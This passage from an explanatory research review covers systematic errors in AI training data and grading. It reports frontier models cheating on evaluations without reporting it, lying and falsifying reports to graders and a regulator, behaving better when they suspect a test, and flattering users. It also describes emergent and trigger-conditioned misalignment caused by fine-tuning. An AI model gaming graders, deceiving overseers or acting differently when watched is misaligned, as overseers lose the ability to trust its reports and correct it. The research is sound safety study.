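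Before reading any articles, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Articles about rewards for finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, while articles about rewards for honesty nearly eliminated its lying. That would make sense if it had already learned from its training that graders reward finished tasks. In the early version, both sets of articles reduced lying well below the starting level, and the team suspects that reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own.

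A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar result for a test in which the model suffered consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. It also describes checks on the method. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. This version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap grew far less for a second model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

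The honesty comparison involves only two versions of one model, and o3 is no longer new. But it points to a problem with correcting a faulty grader later. If a model has learned to follow the grader, punishing one kind of cheating may only teach it that the grader no longer rewards that kind.

Current models also respond to hints about what a grader will accept, even without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Expected approval can't fully explain the cheating, because most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

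### Do the newest models cheat less?

Cheating was widespread among the strongest models in the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills, giving them clear rules and an intended route to each solution. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat and none reliably reported doing so. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules and exploited loopholes so often that the evaluator METR couldn't establish how capable it was.

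Tests published in December 2026 give a better picture of some newer models. The security company Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

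These figures compare models at a single point in time, and they can't be compared with the institute's rates because the tasks differ. OpenAI has compared two generations of models on the same tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a range of changes, from Astra's pretraining data to the grading in its reinforcement learning. The theory implies that better grading should help, but OpenAI hasn't separated its effect from that of the other changes.

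Low cheating rates in a test could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

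The two sets of figures support both readings. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the warning, so it had improved, but the warning lowered its cheating rate much further, as expected of a model that behaves better when it believes someone is grading its conduct. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 did exploit a known weakness in the scoring of another task, a programming problem.

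## How much consistent bad data is enough, and how far does the deviation spread?

In the mailbox example, wrong labels did lasting harm where they outnumbered correct ones among emails the filter couldn't tell apart. Their share of the whole mailbox mattered much less. Fine-tuned chatbots follow a similar rule, but they can also carry one narrow kind of bad answer over to unrelated questions.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

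In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

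They also trained two kinds of control model. The first learned from secure answers to the same requests and showed no broad misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The second learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models also behaved normally on unrelated questions.

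The insecure answers were the same with and without the legitimate purpose, so the answers alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant needs no bad intentions to give a teacher the flawed code they asked for, but probably has some if it gives that code to an unsuspecting user without warning. On this view, fine-tuning teaches a model both the target answers and what sort of assistant would have given them.

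Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first got the same effect by training the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many simpler features, to see which features had grown stronger. One of these normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

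Wang and colleagues think the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Training on bad car advice makes it more like a malicious character, which makes that advice more probable and so lowers the training penalty. A malicious character also gives bad advice on other subjects. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. A reward is a single number and conveys far less than a full example answer, so the malicious character was probably in the model already. Similarly, training on particular tasks strengthens reward-seeking, which is a more general strategy.

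The examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The form of the examples also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written texts about villains didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from those texts did. A likely reason is that the answers present the villain's behavior as the assistant's own instead of a character's.

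### Which share matters?

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it did not appear until 75% was insecure. The feature for dubious characters was already stronger at 5% bad answers, although the tests found no misalignment at that level. The tests sampled the models' answers, and sampling reproduces patterns from a minority of the data, such as the 25% of bad health advice, that greedy decoding would hide.

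A similar study gives less reliable thresholds. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct. In finance, health and law, accuracy rose most steeply between 10% and 25% correct data, and misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. In coding, no mix of correct and incorrect data caused misalignment. The paper names 50% as the turning point, which doesn't fit these results well, and it contradicts itself on whether 10–25% wrong data does serious harm.

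If every answer is bad, a few hundred can be enough. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of its test answers were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, had slightly more effect than training on the full set, while training on 1% had little effect. Individual examples also differed widely in influence, and the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the team chose.

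The good data matters as much as the bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them general questions. Some prompts included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made them look more like the coding examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with and without that instruction.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, Python instruction | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, Python instruction |
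|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of bad data from 20% to 90% made less difference than the Python instruction did. The mailbox rule explains why. Chat looks nothing like a coding task, so in both mixes nearly all the examples that looked like coding tasks had insecure answers, while the ordinary questions had good ones. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code instead, which gave the model no examples of how to answer ordinary questions. That may be why their models were misaligned without any reference to code.

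Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They also produced it by training on recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Good data can also repair a model after bad training. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of helpful chat, which brought misalignment close to zero on ordinary questions but left a misalignment rate of 0.41% with the Python instruction.

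### Why clean examples can strengthen a bad pattern

Adding good data can make a bad pattern easier to learn. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some bad examples have little effect on their own but teach a model a hidden habit when mixed with clean, closely matched examples. The habit appears only when the input contains a feature that the bad examples shared. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest with an intermediate share of bad examples and weak or absent when the data was all bad or all clean.

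In one experiment, the team further trained a network that could already classify handwritten digits. The training data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the team then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of clean data can't explain the rise.

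In the bad examples alone, the label "7" goes with the patch, but it also goes with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The network can blame either. Clean pictures of the same digits rule out the shapes and leave only the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model, which we can simplify. Let the shape have strength *A* and the patch strength *B*, and let training choose weights *u* and *v* so that

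*Au* + *Bv* = 1

for the bad examples. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training usually favours small changes to a model, so suppose it picks the pair with the smallest *u*² + *v*². The patch then contributes

*Bv* = *B*² / (*A*² + *B*²)

If the shape is three times as strong as the patch, the patch contributes only 10% of the effect. Clean digits also require that *Au* = 0, so the patch has to contribute the whole effect.

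For the same reason, contrast is useful when developers want the model to learn a pattern, as with the clips of spoken stock phrases that helped speech recognisers tell speech from silence. But it also means that a developer who tests a batch of data by training on it alone may miss its effect in the full dataset. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, and their regression doesn't explain why enough bad examples sometimes worked without clean ones.

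### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a legitimate request can keep insecure code from changing a model's general behaviour, developers can add such requests to their training data. In inoculation prompting, they include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by datasets of insecure code, cheating on tests and odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such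 as writing insecure code.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to flawed supervision. In one dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high scores and all other reviews had low ones. A model trained on this data did badly on new reviews where the relation was reversed. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

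Log loss may explain this. If the model gives the target a probability *p*, training pushes the target's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does little to make Spanish the model's default.

To test this explanation, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on malicious advice (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026). An AI judge scored the malice of its answers from 0 to 100. Ordinary training gave a score of 92, and training with a random choice of three inoculation prompts gave 32. Before training, those prompts lowered the average penalty on the malicious texts from 3.70 to 3.36, as the explanation predicts. Neutral prompts raised the penalty to 3.83, and models trained with them kept about 95% of the malice. Using different prompts in training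 and testing therefore doesn't alone explain the defence.

But a lower penalty can't be the full explanation. Grant and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which adds a direction associated with malice to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. This reduced the score to 33 even though it raised the penalty. When an already malicious model trained further on malicious advice, steering lowered its final score by 61 points compared with training without a defence, while the three prompts changed it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt helped somewhat more in a milder case, but still far less than steering. At settings strong enough to block nearly all the malice, both methods also kept the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data.

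Inoculation requires developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent, and it may hide that behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the same sentence did not have this effect on a model trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained a model on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of tests. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions said this in at most 1% of tests when the instruction was absent, but nearly always when it was present. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered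 the persona.

Training on legitimate requests for insecure code has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on such requests, presenting each question as part of preparing a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without that framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

Adding clean data can make the problem worse, because it gives the model a contrast with the bad examples. When Clarke and colleagues trained a small model only on examples of cheating, all with an inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions asked with that prompt. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed about where it was before training. A variant that uses an invented word as the cue has a similar problem. In *Inoculation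 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a 2026 paper, telling the model it was in "quarantine mode" raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions similar to the training data, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

Inoculation seems to leave less misalignment behind when the model itself writes the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using prompts that instructed it to do so. When they later repeated the instruction alongside unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The benefit varied between models, and one showed no clear improvement.

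### Are capable models consistently wrong?

These experiments might suggest that advanced models will mostly fail by doing the same wrong thing every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often models actually fail that way. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The researchers used related formulas for multiple-choice questions and programming tests, and called variance's share of the error "incoherence".

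They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. On the same question, attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

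Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

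Averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged, just as collecting more labels removes random errors but not systematic ones. An agent often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a reason to expect less consistent deviation on long, difficult tasks, at least from models like those they tested in summer 2025. But they believe the training objectives for their tasks were largely correct. They divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. As models improve, the first part should shrink along with the variance, but a flaw in the objective would remain and could eventually account for most of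 the error. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

Inconsistent errors can also have a systematic cause. If a model gives a bad answer with probability *p* and a good one otherwise, and we score these as 1 and 0, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is *p*, so the variance's share of it is 1 − *p*. A model that gives a misaligned answer to some question 20% of the time would count as 80% incoherent, even if it learned that answer from thousands of examples with the same fault.

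## Can systematic errors be found and corrected without knowing the right answers?

If every supervisor shares an error, no one can detect it from the labels alone, as with the mailbox's promotions when every label was reversed. Finding shared errors therefore requires either an assumption about what errors look like or information from outside the dataset.

### What a vote can remove

Suppose three raters sort the same emails into spam and good mail, and each gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same email, which happens with a probability of

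3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three raters each mislabel 10% of emails and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If all three make their mistakes on the same emails, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and always unanimous. Real raters usually fall somewhere in between. If all three share half of their mistakes and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more raters with the same shared mistakes cannot bring that below 5%.

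AI judges have many mistakes in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A panel of *k* judges is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones, where φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size is worth more than about 2.6.

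The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers. Some of the apparent mistakes may be cases where the models were right and most people were wrong, which this test can't detect.

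Using different models as judges helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation between mistakes was 0.24 for different models and 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random training seed.

### Looking for labels that surprise a model

Automatic error detection starts by training a model on the flawed labels. The model then predicts labels for examples it did not train on, and people check the labels that differ most from its predictions. The simplest version ranks examples by log loss.

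Sorting the labels by loss works well on the copy of the thousand emails with random flips. The filter gives spam-like emails a spam probability of 0.8, so a correct label has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one a loss of 1.61, which puts all the wrong labels at the top of the list. In the copy with the mislabelled sender, the filter has learned the reversed rule, so the wrong labels have a loss near zero. If someone had already corrected a few of them, the corrected labels would have a high loss and look like the errors.

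*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a more elaborate version. For each class, the method takes the examples with that label and averages the probability the model gives to that class. In the copy with random flips, the average for "spam" is 0.68. The method flags a spam email labeled "good" if its spam probability is 0.8, because that is above the average. It then counts such cases for every pair of classes to estimate how often examples of one class get the label of the other.

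Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, so their method cannot represent a single mislabelled sender. It has still found real errors. In ImageNet, for example, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled as the broader category "projectile". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the method can also miss errors by chance, when a noisy prediction falls just short of the average.

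Using a better model can improve the detection of label errors more than using a better formula. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) ranked film reviews by the loss of fine-tuned language models. People confirmed 69% of the top-ranked labels as errors, compared with 41% for confident learning with a simpler model. Adding confident learning to the language models changed little. Chong and colleagues conclude that people can generally find over half of a dataset's label errors by checking a single-digit percentage of the data this way.

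They also tested whether the source of the errors matters, using tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. They made one version of the data by swapping in wrong labels from individual crowdworkers, and another by using the crowd's majority label throughout. They trained models on the flawed labels, then corrected the highest-loss labels in the test data, choosing as many labels as there were errors. The table shows the results.

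| Source of the errors | Share of labels wrong | Errors found | Measured accuracy before correction | Measured accuracy after correction | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 5% | 66% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Majority of the crowd | 20% | 48% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 82.0% |

The errors of individuals made the model look worse than it was, and correction removed almost all of this distortion. When the errors came from the majority, the model looked better than it was, and most of the distortion remained after correction. The majority version also had four times as many errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the source of the errors caused the difference.

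An audit of a much larger collection shows how much such methods can miss. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. Volunteers read every page for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the "letter" category, 31% were wrong, and most of the mislabeled pages that they could assign to another category were memos.

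Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven different models. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had judged wrong or doubtful. The model with the highest accuracy against the original labels found the fewest, as we would expect if it had learned the archive's wrong conventions best. Many of the bad labels belonged to pages that fit none of the 16 categories, but the method did little better on pages with a clear correct label. It was still an efficient way to find some errors, since between 40% and 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong, compared with 11.8% of test labels overall.

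### Searching for answers that fit together

A capable model may have learned the right answer even if everyone who labelled the data was wrong. Elicitation without labels tries to extract that knowledge by looking for answers that are consistent with one another.

One method, contrast-consistent search, turns each claim into two statements, one affirming it and one denying it. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's activations and gives each statement a probability of being true. If *p* is the probability for the affirming statement and *n* for the denying one, training minimises

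(*p* + *n* − 1)² + min(*p*, *n*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false. A probe that tracks truth gets a perfect score, but so does a probe for any other clear yes-or-no property. For example, if the prompt mentions a character called Alice, a probe that gives a probability of 1 to whatever Alice believes and 0 to its denial has zero penalty on every claim, however often Alice is wrong. Reversing all the answers leaves a perfect score unchanged, so the method can't determine which half of the statements is true.

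Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods under more realistic conditions than earlier studies. The work, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Besides probes, the team tested bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and then receives them as worked examples in its next prompt. They also tested a probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

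The first challenge was data in which another property was more prominent than truth. The team gave the smaller model one right and one wrong solution to each maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. When the team asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were true, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

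The second challenge was unbalanced data. The methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% harmless. The score was the chance of ranking a random harmless and malicious pair correctly, so guessing gets 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which didn't use the unbalanced data, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

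For the third challenge, the team mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but most methods were about equally confident about both. In one case, bootstrapping produced perfectly consistent labels that marked every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

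Two possible fixes were to combine many probes, in case one of them tracked truth, and to combine the search for consistency with training on easy labelled examples. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. For instance, combined probes avoided the political pattern in the fact-checking test but failed a similar test with online comments.

The results may even overstate how well some of the methods work, because the team decided which half of the statements was true by picking the direction that scored better against the correct answers, which nobody could do in a real application. On the other hand, the study left out methods that fine-tune the whole model. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct answers exist for testing, a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

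### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training makes a model's answers more alike across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt, usually by fine-tuning it on its own outputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models they had first trained to have one of four faults. The table shows how often the fault became less common.

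| Fault | Share of runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Cheating on graded tasks | 63% |
| Relying on an irrelevant cue in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Confirming users' wrong answers | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The models they studied cheated in many different ways, but their flattery followed a fixed template of validation and praise. One method trained the model to process a prompt the same way with and without a cue that invites agreement. It reduced cheating in all 20 runs but increased false agreement by 18.8 percentage points on average. Earlier work had found that similar training reduces flattery in ordinary models. The results probably differ because these models already gave flattering answers without the cue, and the training taught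 them to do the same with it. The five methods that generate labels increased flattery by 19.8 points in a Llama model without prior chatbot training, but hardly changed it in the version with that training.

In a further experiment, Africa and Mani took a small Llama model that cheated and replaced some of its self-generated training answers with answers from another model. One source was an ordinary model of the same size, with 8 billion parameters, and the other was a stronger model with 70 billion.

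| Share of answers replaced | Reduction in cheating, weaker source | Reduction in cheating, stronger source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 24.9% |
| 25% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 2.4% |

Answers from the weaker model helped, while answers from the stronger one nearly cancelled the benefit. Africa and Mani suggest that the larger model's answers may differ too much from what the small model would write, but they did not test this. The figures must be relative reductions, because the model cheated in only 22.8% of tests to begin with. The two results in the top row should be the same, since neither involved any replacement, but they differ by about 5 points, so a gap that large can arise without any change in the labels. The trend is much larger, but it comes from one model and one fault.

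### Do the label errors fall where the model already errs?

Training on a model's own majority answer has an obvious weakness. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 70% of its attempts, a vote among five attempts picks that answer 84% of the time. Training on the result makes the mistake more common still. *SIMIT* measures this effect with

δ = P(label wrong | model wrong) − P(label wrong | model right)

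A δ (delta) of zero means label errors are as common on questions the model gets right as on those it gets wrong, while a high δ means the labels mostly repeat the model's own mistakes.

One study compared SIMIT with four existing methods for training a model to answer questions about images without access to the correct answers. The existing methods reward answers that the model's attempts agree on or that the model itself grades highly. SIMIT instead has the model make up a similar question, choose its answer, and then generate a picture to match. That answer becomes the label, and it can be correct even if the model would have failed the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the labels were correct without being told which method had produced them.

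| Source of the labels | Wrong where the model was wrong | Wrong where the model was right | δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 61.5% | 21.7% | +39.9 |
| Clusters of similar answers (EMPO) | 69.2% | 25.4% | +43.8 |
| Frequency of each answer (TTRV) | 85.0% | 5.9% | +79.1 |
| Model's own grades (SRLM) | 54.5% | 32.3% | +22.3 |
| Made-up questions and pictures (SIMIT) | 6.3% | 12.8% | −6.5 |

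On one set of photographs, the model often answered "unanswerable" when the picture contained the answer. With TTRL, "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of training steps, so the model rarely got a better answer to learn from.

SIMIT corrected 14.4% of the model's wrong answers and made 2.0% of its right answers wrong. The best of the other methods corrected 9.3% and also made 2.0% of the right answers wrong. These results support making labels in a way that doesn't depend on the model's answer to the original question. But the comparison still relied on known answers, because the researchers tuned every method on 50 correctly labelled examples per task, and calculating δ requires a judge who knows which answers are right.

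### What outside information adds

A small set of trusted labels can settle a question that the original labels leave open. Suppose 80% of the mailbox's promotions are spam but only 20% are labelled as spam. If an expert checks 20 promotions, there is only about a 0.3% chance that half or fewer turn out to be spam. An expert who doesn't know where to look can check 100 random emails, which will include about 20 promotions. Rare groups require many more checks. If the mislabelled group makes up 1% of the data, it takes about 2,000 random checks to find 20 examples, and 100 checks would miss the group entirely 37% of the time.

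Developers can use a set of trusted labels while keeping the rest of the data. The trusted labels let them estimate how often the other labels are flipped and correct for it, or trace similar errors, as Ladhak and colleagues did with 20 corrected summaries. Trusted labels can also come from an easier task, like the number comparisons that helped the larger Llama model spot malicious commands.

Checking every label is slow. Seven student volunteers took about two years to review RVL-CDIP, and the project lead rechecked every label they rejected or doubted. After Larson and Leach repaired the collection and retrained 13 models, the models' accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from other repairs, such as removing duplicates, rather than from the new labels.

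Checking a sample gives much of the same information as a full review. Larson and Leach had earlier checked 16,000 training documents, 5% of the total, and estimated an error rate of 9.8%, compared with 10.45% in the full review. But some patterns were only visible in the full review, such as press releases appearing in two different categories.

Trusted labels also require definitions of the categories, and RVL-CDIP had never had written ones. Larson and Leach based some of their definitions on the existing labels. For example, they assigned bank cheques to "budget" because more cheques were labelled "budget" than "invoice". This makes the labels consistent, but it can't show whether the archive's staff had meant something else.

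AI judges can replace only some of the trusted labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The SIMIT researchers switched off two parts of their method and compared self-made examples with up to 2,000 human-labelled ones. On the six tasks where the self-made examples clearly helped, they produced between 7% and 79% of the gain that human labels did.

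Supervisors with different blind spots are more useful for finding errors than for outvoting them. Suppose two raters make the same mistakes on 10% of emails, and a third also makes mistakes on 10%, but independently. The first two always outvote the third, so the majority is still wrong on 10% of emails. But the third rater disagrees with them on 18% of emails, and those include nine tenths of the shared mistakes. An expert who checks only the disputed emails would cut the error rate from 10% to 1%.

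It is hard to find a supervisor whose mistakes really are different. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges' mistakes ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the pair. By the formula for panels, the least correlated pair was equivalent to 1.7 independent judges and the most correlated pair to 1.2. Measuring these correlations also requires some correct answers.

Real outcomes can supply labels without relying on anyone's judgement of the example. For instance, a program runs or crashes, and a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumour that a radiologist reported. None of these audits and experiments measured how much such checks improve a model. Outcomes can arrive late or only for some cases. If a spam filter deletes a good message, the recipient may never report the loss. Outcomes are also useful only if they reflect what the developer wants. A thumbs-up is a real outcome of a conversation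 with a chatbot, but the chatbot can get one by flattering the user.
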